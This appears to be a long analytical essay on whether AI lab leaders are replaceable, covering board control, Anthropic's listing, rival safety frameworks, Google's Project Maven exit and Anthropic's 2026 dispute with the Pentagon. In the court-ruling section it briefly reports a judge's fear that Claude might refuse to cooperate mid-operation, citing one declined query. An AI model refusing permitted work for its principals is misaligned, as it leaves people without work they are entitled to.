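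On paper, directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Amodei. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that these directors hold four of the seven board seats, and that dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes. A trust in conflict with Amodei would therefore be safe from dissolution as long as one founder took its side. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School nevertheless told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralize the trust if they disagreed with it about delaying a model. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat their directors, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff would also have a legal route.

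| Lab | Who can remove its head | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, which the foundation appoints | Staff and investors who could leave, as in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | All seven founders, with enough shareholder votes, could dissolve the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Little, since the lab is a division |
| SpaceX's AI business | Musk | Nothing, unless the head is Musk himself |
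| Meta's Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg | Nothing, for the same reason |

Google DeepMind's head has the weakest formal position of any lab leader with a model near the frontier. Demis Hassabis answered to Alphabet's chief executive, as Koray Kavukcuoglu does now, and Google's founders hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Alphabet could overrule the lab's head on a release without a public struggle, so outsiders would probably never hear of it.

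Musk and Zuckerberg, by contrast, control their companies' votes, so no board can remove them. Premise 5 is weakest for them, because neither can truthfully say that he would lose his job by slowing down, though he could still lose money, staff and rank. But their labs trail the leading ones, so a pause by either alone would hardly delay the frontier.

### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, and planned to raise another $26 billion from private buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

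The new shareholders cannot vote Amodei out, since all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the votes. Amazon and Alphabet, the two largest corporate investors, each own about a tenth of Anthropic, but their shares have no vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Amodei has no majority of his own, since his shares carry about 1.6% of the votes, as Financial Express reports, and he is one of seven in the founders' company.

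The listing constrains Amodei through the share price. Tallarita says the price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, which gives investors a reason to press the company. A fall in the price would also hurt the people closest to him. NPR estimates that 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average, though holdings must vary greatly. If a delayed model cut the share price by 10%, employees would lose an average of more than $4 million each on paper, and each founder would lose about $2 billion. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects this wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

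Amodei draws the opposite conclusion. On the day of the listing he promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure, and said that the money strengthened the company's resolve. He has a point, because a lab with more than $100 billion in new cash does not have to persuade investors again next month and can risk disappointing them. How long this lasts depends on how fast it spends the money. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still unprofitable and had taken on $6.2 billion of debt.

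In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, credits agreement between the trust and the founders, but adds that they "felt they were leading the pack" at the time. The race model would predict this, since a lead gives a lab room for precautions. A delay while Anthropic is behind and its staff are watching the share price would be a much harder test of the promise.

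The founders' control also depends on their staying. If fewer than three remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic's investors are therefore relying on particular people, and the company's rules are written as though those people are hard to replace.

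### What changed when leaders did

After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI replaced a board that included academics and researchers with directors from business and technology, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*. The company's revenue then grew from an expected $1 billion in 2023 to $13.1 billion in 2025. The change of directors removed an obstacle to Altman, but it probably did little to set the company's commercial direction. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year before the crisis, and demand for such products was rising everywhere. Anthropic had no comparable upheaval, yet it also grew very fast and went public first.

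The departure of OpenAI's safety leaders in 2024 is harder to interpret. Sutskever left in May, and said under oath that he had a new vision better suited to a new company. Jan Leike, who led safety research with him, left the same month. Leike complained that OpenAI had put products before safety while he was still there, so his leaving cannot have caused all of that change. It may have made matters worse, since OpenAI lost someone who argued for caution, and many of the remaining safety staff followed. In the same months, OpenAI also had a new board, and Anthropic overtook it twice on Epoch AI's index. Outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's later conduct was due to the departures and how much to a closer race.

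OpenAI lost more executives in 2026, and Brockman now in effect runs its day-to-day operations, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*. If the company carries on as before, that will show that it can manage without Altman's daily attention, but not that it could manage under someone with different views, because Brockman resigned in 2023 rather than stay without Altman.

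Meta changed its policy after a change of leader, but the new leader may not have caused it. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new AI lab in 2025. Meta had been known for its Llama models, which anyone could download and run, but under Wang it kept its leading models closed. Wang may have persuaded Zuckerberg to do this. However, the last Llama models had disappointed users, rivals could copy whatever Meta gave away, and Zuckerberg had the final say both before and after Wang arrived. Like the boards that Fee and colleagues studied, Zuckerberg may have picked a new leader because he already wanted a new policy. Only a record of what he had decided before hiring Wang could show this.

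## Did founding safety-minded labs change the industry?

People who distrusted the head of an AI lab have more often started another lab than replaced the person in charge. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want Google to build advanced AI first. Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever tried to replace Altman, and after that failed he started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All these founders rejected premise 3 of the replaceability argument, that another lab would do the work about as safely. But each new lab also strengthened premise 1, because it added a company able to do what the others declined to do.

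### Why the founders started their labs

DeepMind is a partial exception. When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, hardly any company was trying to build human-level AI, so it had no obvious rival. Hassabis still planned for rivals. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invested early in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, described the plan in an April 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu. DeepMind would gain a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use up the lead making the technology safer.

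Google bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, also proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its researchers like start-up employees. Altman was already using the replaceability argument as a reason to start a lab.

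At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI. In response, he wanted an open-source nonprofit, his idea of the opposite of Google, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

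Musk stood to gain from this account, because he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, but his emails from the time are consistent with it. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* (Tom's Hardware). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Musk's fear counts as enmity in the race model because it was about what DeepMind would do with an AI that worked.

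Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it did not focus enough on safety, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed, and that the group felt it had to leave soon because the cost of training a competitive model was rising so fast that it might be too late if they waited. Amodei's own explanation is that he believed a company that built AI carefully could reduce the danger from everyone's models as well as its own.

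Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They objected to the commercial race but still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Investors gave the company $1 billion within three months.

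### What it cost to compete with Google

Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because a smaller figure would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors.

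By 2017 the founders worried that AGI would need more money than any charity could raise, according to a court filing quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*. Musk resigned in 2018. Altman testified that Musk no longer believed OpenAI could be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019. Its lawyer told the jury that this was critical for buying computing power and paying top scientists to stay competitive with DeepMind, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026).

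OpenAI's lawyer had good reason to call the change necessary. The founders could have kept a small nonprofit that published safety research, but it could not have rivaled Google, as they had set out to do. Within four years, trying to keep up had led OpenAI to give up part of what was supposed to make it different.

### How the Race to the Top is supposed to work

Amodei argues that a lab can compete and still pull its rivals towards safer conduct. In his November 2026 essay, he describes several ways this "Race to the Top" happens. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, which gives other companies a reason to match them. Published analyses of the risks help society oversee the industry. He adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

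Amodei describes the effect of recruiting in the most detail. When a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

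This could work, because few people know how to build a frontier model and a lab that keeps losing them has a problem. Tallinn told Hsu that leaders who admit the dangers of AI have more legitimacy with their staff, many of whom understand those dangers. He thinks the billions Mark Zuckerberg spent on hiring are some evidence that dismissing the dangers is expensive. But Meta's models had also fallen behind, which makes recruiting harder for any company. The spending also attracted people, including even Gross, who left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025.

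Outsiders can't easily check Amodei's account of recruiting, because he calls the practice "X" and doesn't name the companies that were interested in it. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise the practice to show Anthropic that they fit its culture, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. Rivals also have the most reason to copy practices that impress recruits and cost little, which describes publishing a policy much better than delaying a model.

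Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up the field. He maintains that it still works, though less well, for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate. He also sees less reason for Anthropic to be first if it can influence its rivals from second place.

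Anthropic once tried to avoid this difficulty by staying behind. In March 2023 it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It had also held back its first Claude model in 2022. But Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, took first place on Epoch AI's index. Amodei says Anthropic has since given up revenue and large parts of its lead to keep to its mission, and he thinks its record justifies the strategy. Whether it does depends on how much rivals copied Anthropic.

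### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety policy?

The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied required safeguards to levels of model capability. For instance, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain protections in place before going further. In a statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic called it the first policy of its kind. The dates are consistent with the claim that other labs followed.

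| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven American companies promise the White House to test models for dangers before release |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a general outline for such policies |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is writing a policy of its own |
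| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic. All three documents list dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and say which safeguards each threshold requires. In Seoul the companies, which included Meta, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks of this type by the Paris summit. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

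Government pressure could have produced the same sequence. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and OpenAI made its announcement a few days before it. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Both companies may simply have wanted something to show at the summits.

The labs also shared advisers. METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing the idea and pitching it to companies in 2023, and early that year it tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. On this account, Anthropic was the first to adopt an idea that other labs were likely to hear about anyway. In *Two Anthropics*, the blogger Philipp Dubach suggests that some of the similarity between the frameworks comes from large labs working in parallel under similar regulatory pressure.

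These explanations partly depend on Anthropic. Officials find it easier to recommend what some company already does, and Anthropic's policy showed that a commercial lab could adopt such a policy and still raise money. Anthropic most likely brought the frameworks forward by some months and influenced their design, but METR and the British government would probably have obtained something similar without it. OpenAI's internal drafts would help to settle this. If its staff began writing their framework before Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, that policy can hardly have been the cause.

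A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and that duty remains even though Anthropic has since weakened its own policy. A legal duty is also harder for a rival to drop than a practice it copied to please recruits.

The safeguards labs deploy are a better test of influence than the policies they publish, because a policy is easier to copy than the measures it requires. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did something similar in July for ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks on a computer. The short gap is consistent with OpenAI imitating Anthropic. But each lab may also have been following its own policy, since both had reached similar capabilities at about the same time and both policies called for protections at that point.

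The clearest instance of copying is from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman publicly promised that OpenAI would do the same, before any law required it. The White House accord signed later that month recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. OpenAI had its own reason to reassure people after that summer's security failures, but its promise was so specific, and came so soon after Anthropic's, that coincidence is very unlikely.

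Mowshowitz praises both commitments but reports that the labs have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. So Anthropic did change what a competitor was willing to promise, but neither lab fully followed through.

### Did the new labs speed up the race?

The opposing case is that every new lab brought money, talent and another competitor into a race that its founders feared. Tallinn felt this conflict when he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He told Semafor in 2023 that he was glad to have a lab focused on safety, but "this is proliferation".

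Tallinn's theory as an investor had been that his money would displace money from investors who didn't care about safety. That can work within one company, if the founders accept a careful investor instead of a careless one. It does much less for the industry, because the careless investor can put the same money into another AI company. Anthropic did not rely on careful investors for long, since Google had invested $300 million by the spring of 2023. Google's investment also suggests that Anthropic would have found funds without Tallinn, which weakens the charge against him but not the one against the company.

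The effect on talent is more complicated. Musk says he poached Sutskever from Google for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, but a researcher who moves between labs adds nobody to the field. The stronger charge is that safety-minded labs recruit people who would otherwise have stayed out. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, the activist Mikhail Samin claims that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gives no exact count, but the claim is plausible and follows from Amodei's own account of recruiting. If a reputation for safety attracts people who care about safety, some of them will end up making the models more powerful.

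The new labs also shortened the lead that any one lab could hold. Tallinn says that Hassabis's plan to build up a lead and then stop "didn't work" once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed. People and ideas move between the labs so easily that they stay close together, and a company that slows down drops out of the race. By the delay formula, a careful front-runner gains less time by stopping when its lead is shorter. People who thought somebody else would build AI anyway made that more certain by founding these companies.

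Hassabis's plan might have failed even without these companies, because once Google owned DeepMind, he would have needed Google's consent to stop just when the technology looked most valuable.

Amodei tried something similar inside OpenAI. Hao reports that he urged the company to make GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as large as possible, while colleagues wanted to go more gradually. He hoped that a long lead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before releasing it. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of announcing it. The lead also depended on the knowledge of a few dozen people, and several of those who had built the model then left with Amodei to found Anthropic, a new competitor.

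Nobody has measured how much earlier AI arrived because of these companies, but published model sizes allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ten times as many as any earlier language model of the usual kind. Other companies' largest models had grown from 0.34 billion parameters in October 2018 (Google's BERT) to 17 billion in February 2020 (a Microsoft model), a factor of 50 in 16 months. At that rate, another company would have reached 175 billion nine or ten months later, around the end of November 2020, about six months after GPT-3 appeared in late May.

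Six months is probably too low an estimate of the delay without OpenAI. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had encouraged other companies to build larger ones, and each tenfold increase was harder to pay for than the last. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, proposed pooling computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the proposal until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers who wanted to follow GPT-3. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got a billion dollars for such a vague project. If Hao is right, the delay might have been several years.

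OpenAI probably sped up the release of a product that anyone could use more than it sped up the underlying capability. Google was already building large models but was much slower to release them. It showed a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public, and in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, it announced a language model with 540 billion parameters. ChatGPT set off the rush of investment that funded later development.

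The charge of accelerating AI development is harder to prove against Anthropic. It released Claude only after ChatGPT, so it did not start the rush to release chatbots. Its later models did force OpenAI and Google to respond, as Amodei's remark about accelerating the field implies, but the boom was already under way and the two companies were also competing with each other. Safe Superintelligence has had less effect on its rivals' products because it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

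### Backers who changed their minds

In the spring of 2023, Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter, organized by an institute he co-founded, that asked for a six-month pause. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train a model.

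By April 2026 he had become slightly more hopeful about the companies. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release, and he told Hsu that this was the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not regulate themselves. He hoped that one company's restraint would relieve the pressure on the others. He had not directly influenced the decision, because each investor had less influence as the company grew. He also said that he could not make any lab act against its wishes. This is discouraging, because he led Anthropic's first funding round in order to have influence.

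Musk also regrets his part. He told the court he had been "a fool" to give OpenAI $38 million, but he was complaining that a charity had become an $800 billion company, not that it had sped up the race. He signed the same letter in 2023 and started xAI that year.

No founder of a leading lab has yet shut it down or merged it with a competitor to reduce the number of companies in the race. The closest anyone came was in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger.

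## What happened when labs refused a customer or held back a product?

The head of a lab can refuse a customer or hold back a product without shutting anything down. These refusals are good tests of the replaceability argument because outsiders can often see who did the work instead, how soon, and on what terms.

### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google became a subcontractor that September. After journalists revealed its role in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and roughly a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published AI principles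 that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

Other contractors took over without any visible gap. Anduril, a defence start-up, was working on Maven before Google's contract ran out, and by the end of 2019 the press had reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's part. Google had given nine months' notice, which left plenty of time to find a replacement.

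The new contractors accepted fewer limits. Palantir never made a promise like Google's, and Maven grew under Palantir from a tool for labelling video into the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports an October 2026 interview in which Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, defended the use of AI in targeting. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. The figure comes from the seller, but it gives an idea of how much the project has changed.

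Google's refusal did not stop the military from getting this technology, and there is no sign that it delayed the military. It changed who supplied the technology, and perhaps how carefully they did so, since thousands of engineers who might have objected were no longer involved.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. By the end of 2022 it was sharing a successor contract with three rivals. On 4 February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis and his Google colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

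Pichai was chief executive when Google made the pledge and when it dropped it, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal. His staff had pushed him into the refusal. The episode is therefore better evidence of the pressures on Google, from employees in 2018 and from competitors in 2025, than of Pichai's own convictions.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Eight years after Google's decision, Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon on his own initiative. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

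In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. The best record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

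Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought today's AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, but he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and offered to help with research to improve the technology. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life.

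| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, orders that all the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply chain risk; OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Department |
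| 2 March | OpenAI and the Department add stricter wording on surveillance |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 4 March | The Department's negotiator emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth made the replaceability argument as a customer, telling Amodei that the Department had many other vendors and that none had ever raised these concerns. OpenAI's agreement three days later seems to support him. But Hegseth also warned that he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. That warning suggests he didn't think the other vendors' models were just as good.

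### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third against high-stakes automated decisions. The company claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, and the published wording supports part of that claim.

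| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", subject to conditions |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is now legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control |
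| Enforcement | The contract alone | OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers with its own filters, and its cleared staff take part |

OpenAI accepted a weaker rule on weapons. The ban applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and human judgment but does not prohibit such weapons altogether. OpenAI replies that its models cannot power autonomous weapons anyway, because it will not install the models on devices in the field. That makes such use harder but does not rule it out, since a drone with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

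The surveillance clauses are closer, differing only in the word "intentionally". Anthropic had told the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and a ban on intentional surveillance does not cover that.

OpenAI has the better case on enforcement. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits by technical means or see how the Department used Claude. OpenAI can see and block at least some of what happens on its own servers. It therefore took the job with weaker promises but stronger means of keeping them, so it was neither an exact copy of Anthropic nor the reckless substitute that the "better us than them" argument assumes. This comparison relies on clauses that OpenAI chose to publish, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the full terms the Department proposed to Anthropic are not public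 either.

Anthropic's refusal probably improved OpenAI's contract. In its announcement, OpenAI responds to Anthropic's arguments one at a time, and the clause it added on 2 March covers data bought from commercial sources, the example Amodei had used four days earlier. OpenAI also says it asked the Department to offer the same terms to every lab. If Anthropic had quietly signed, OpenAI would have had much less reason to negotiate these terms.

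### Seven months to replace Claude

The Department found another supplier within hours but took about seven months to stop using Claude, though Hegseth had allowed six. Vincent reported in September that officials were still moving classified work to other models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Department confirmed early in October that it had stopped, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

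The Department had a motive to stop using Claude sooner. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, citing the BBC, reports that the Department used Claude until about the end of September for research, analysis and intelligence, and to support operations against Iran. Claude was part of Palantir's Maven system and helped analysts identify possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are hard to remove once an organisation has built them into its work.

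According to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar said in October that the Department had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. Palantir runs the platform and would not want to admit to a disruption. Sankar named xAI, OpenAI and Google as the new suppliers, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can run on its own machines. Google is therefore supplying AI to the Pentagon again, possibly for the programme it left in 2019. Nobody has published the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Suppliers of open-weight models have no filters running and no staff present, so OpenAI's contract is a poor guide to how all the substitutes are used.

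Amodei made Claude easier to replace by promising to keep it available for as long as the move to another provider required. Withdrawing it at once would have hurt a military that went to war with Iran the day after the ban, and Trump had threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. But the offer meant that the military never had to go without, so the refusal could not delay anything.

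Outsiders also cannot tell whether the refusal prevented anything. The Department says it has no plans for mass surveillance of Americans, and there is no public evidence that any lab's model has been used for that or to run a fully autonomous weapon. The refusal did move a large customer from Anthropic to its competitors. It made OpenAI's contract with that customer safer, but its effect on how safely the other competitors will serve the customer is unknown.

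### The price of refusing

Besides changing suppliers, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a measure intended for sabotage and subversion that, according to Amodei, the United States had never applied to an American company. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

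Two courts have reached different conclusions about these measures, partly because Hegseth used two laws.

In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The law at issue concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. She found no reason to think Anthropic would do so, since it cannot alter or switch off a model once the Department has installed it. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it in public. The Department had given Anthropic top security clearance while the same restrictions were in force, and its threats began only after the dispute reached the press. She stressed that the Department could still choose another supplier.

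The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the parallel designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law covering the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system. The majority did not think the law required a hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and cited a case in which it had declined to answer an agency's researchers. Judge Lin had attributed the same incident to a fault in a commercial version, which Anthropic promptly helped to fix. The appeals court also concluded that the government was reacting to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term, not to its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit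 Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Both rulings stand for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

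If Judge Lin is right, a company that quietly refuses a military contract should lose only the contract, and the heavier penalty comes from speaking out. On the appeals court's view, refusing is enough to bring the heavier penalty. That reasoning could even apply to OpenAI, whose filters can interrupt the military's work in progress. Anthropic could not do that with its installed models. A lab leader who expects to be penalized this way for refusing has more reason to sign, which makes another refusal less likely.

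Yet Amodei kept his job, and in November Anthropic completed a record share sale. Trump met him at the White House twice in one week around the time the Pentagon stopped using Claude, and government agencies used its Mythos model during the dispute. So premise 5, that a leader whose restraint hurts the lab soon gives way or loses the job, was false in this case. But Anthropic had a fast-growing business outside the military, and a lab that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income could hardly have done the same.

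### The chatbots Google and Anthropic held back

Holding back a product differs from refusing a customer because no customer is asking for the product by name and competitors may not know it exists. Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Google showed LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the engineers behind Google's work on chatbots, wanted the public to use it, but Google's managers worried about false and offensive answers. The two engineers left that year and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. By then Google was letting small groups of people try LaMDA in a restricted app.

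Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, to avoid speeding up AI progress. In one respect this choice was costlier than Google's, because Google had a profitable search engine to protect and Anthropic was a new company with almost nothing to sell.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about eighteen months after Google showed LaMDA and perhaps half a year after Anthropic had a usable Claude. The chatbot was free to anyone with an account, and it had training and filters meant to reduce harmful answers. These safeguards were probably similar in kind to those Google or Anthropic would have used. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

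Anthropic's restraint may even have hastened the launch of ChatGPT. Karen Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders heard in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and gave their staff about two weeks to release one. The rumour was true, but OpenAI had no way of knowing that Anthropic meant to wait, because Anthropic had announced neither the model nor the decision. A public promise to wait might have reassured OpenAI.

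### What ChatGPT set off

Google's managers treated ChatGPT as an emergency, and its rivals moved quickly too.

| Date | Days after ChatGPT | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | 68 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA |
| 7 February 2023 | 69 | Microsoft adds an OpenAI chatbot to its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March 2023 | 104 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
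| 21 March 2023 | 111 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |
| 20 April 2023 | 141 | Google announces the merger of its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind |

Someone who thinks lab leaders are replaceable can point out that two companies held back and the public got a chatbot anyway. Anthropic had held back for months when OpenAI released its chatbot. OpenAI may have been just as replaceable, because Character.AI was already open to the public and Meta had released a chatbot in August 2022. On this view, Altman's decision affected only which company's chatbot became famous.

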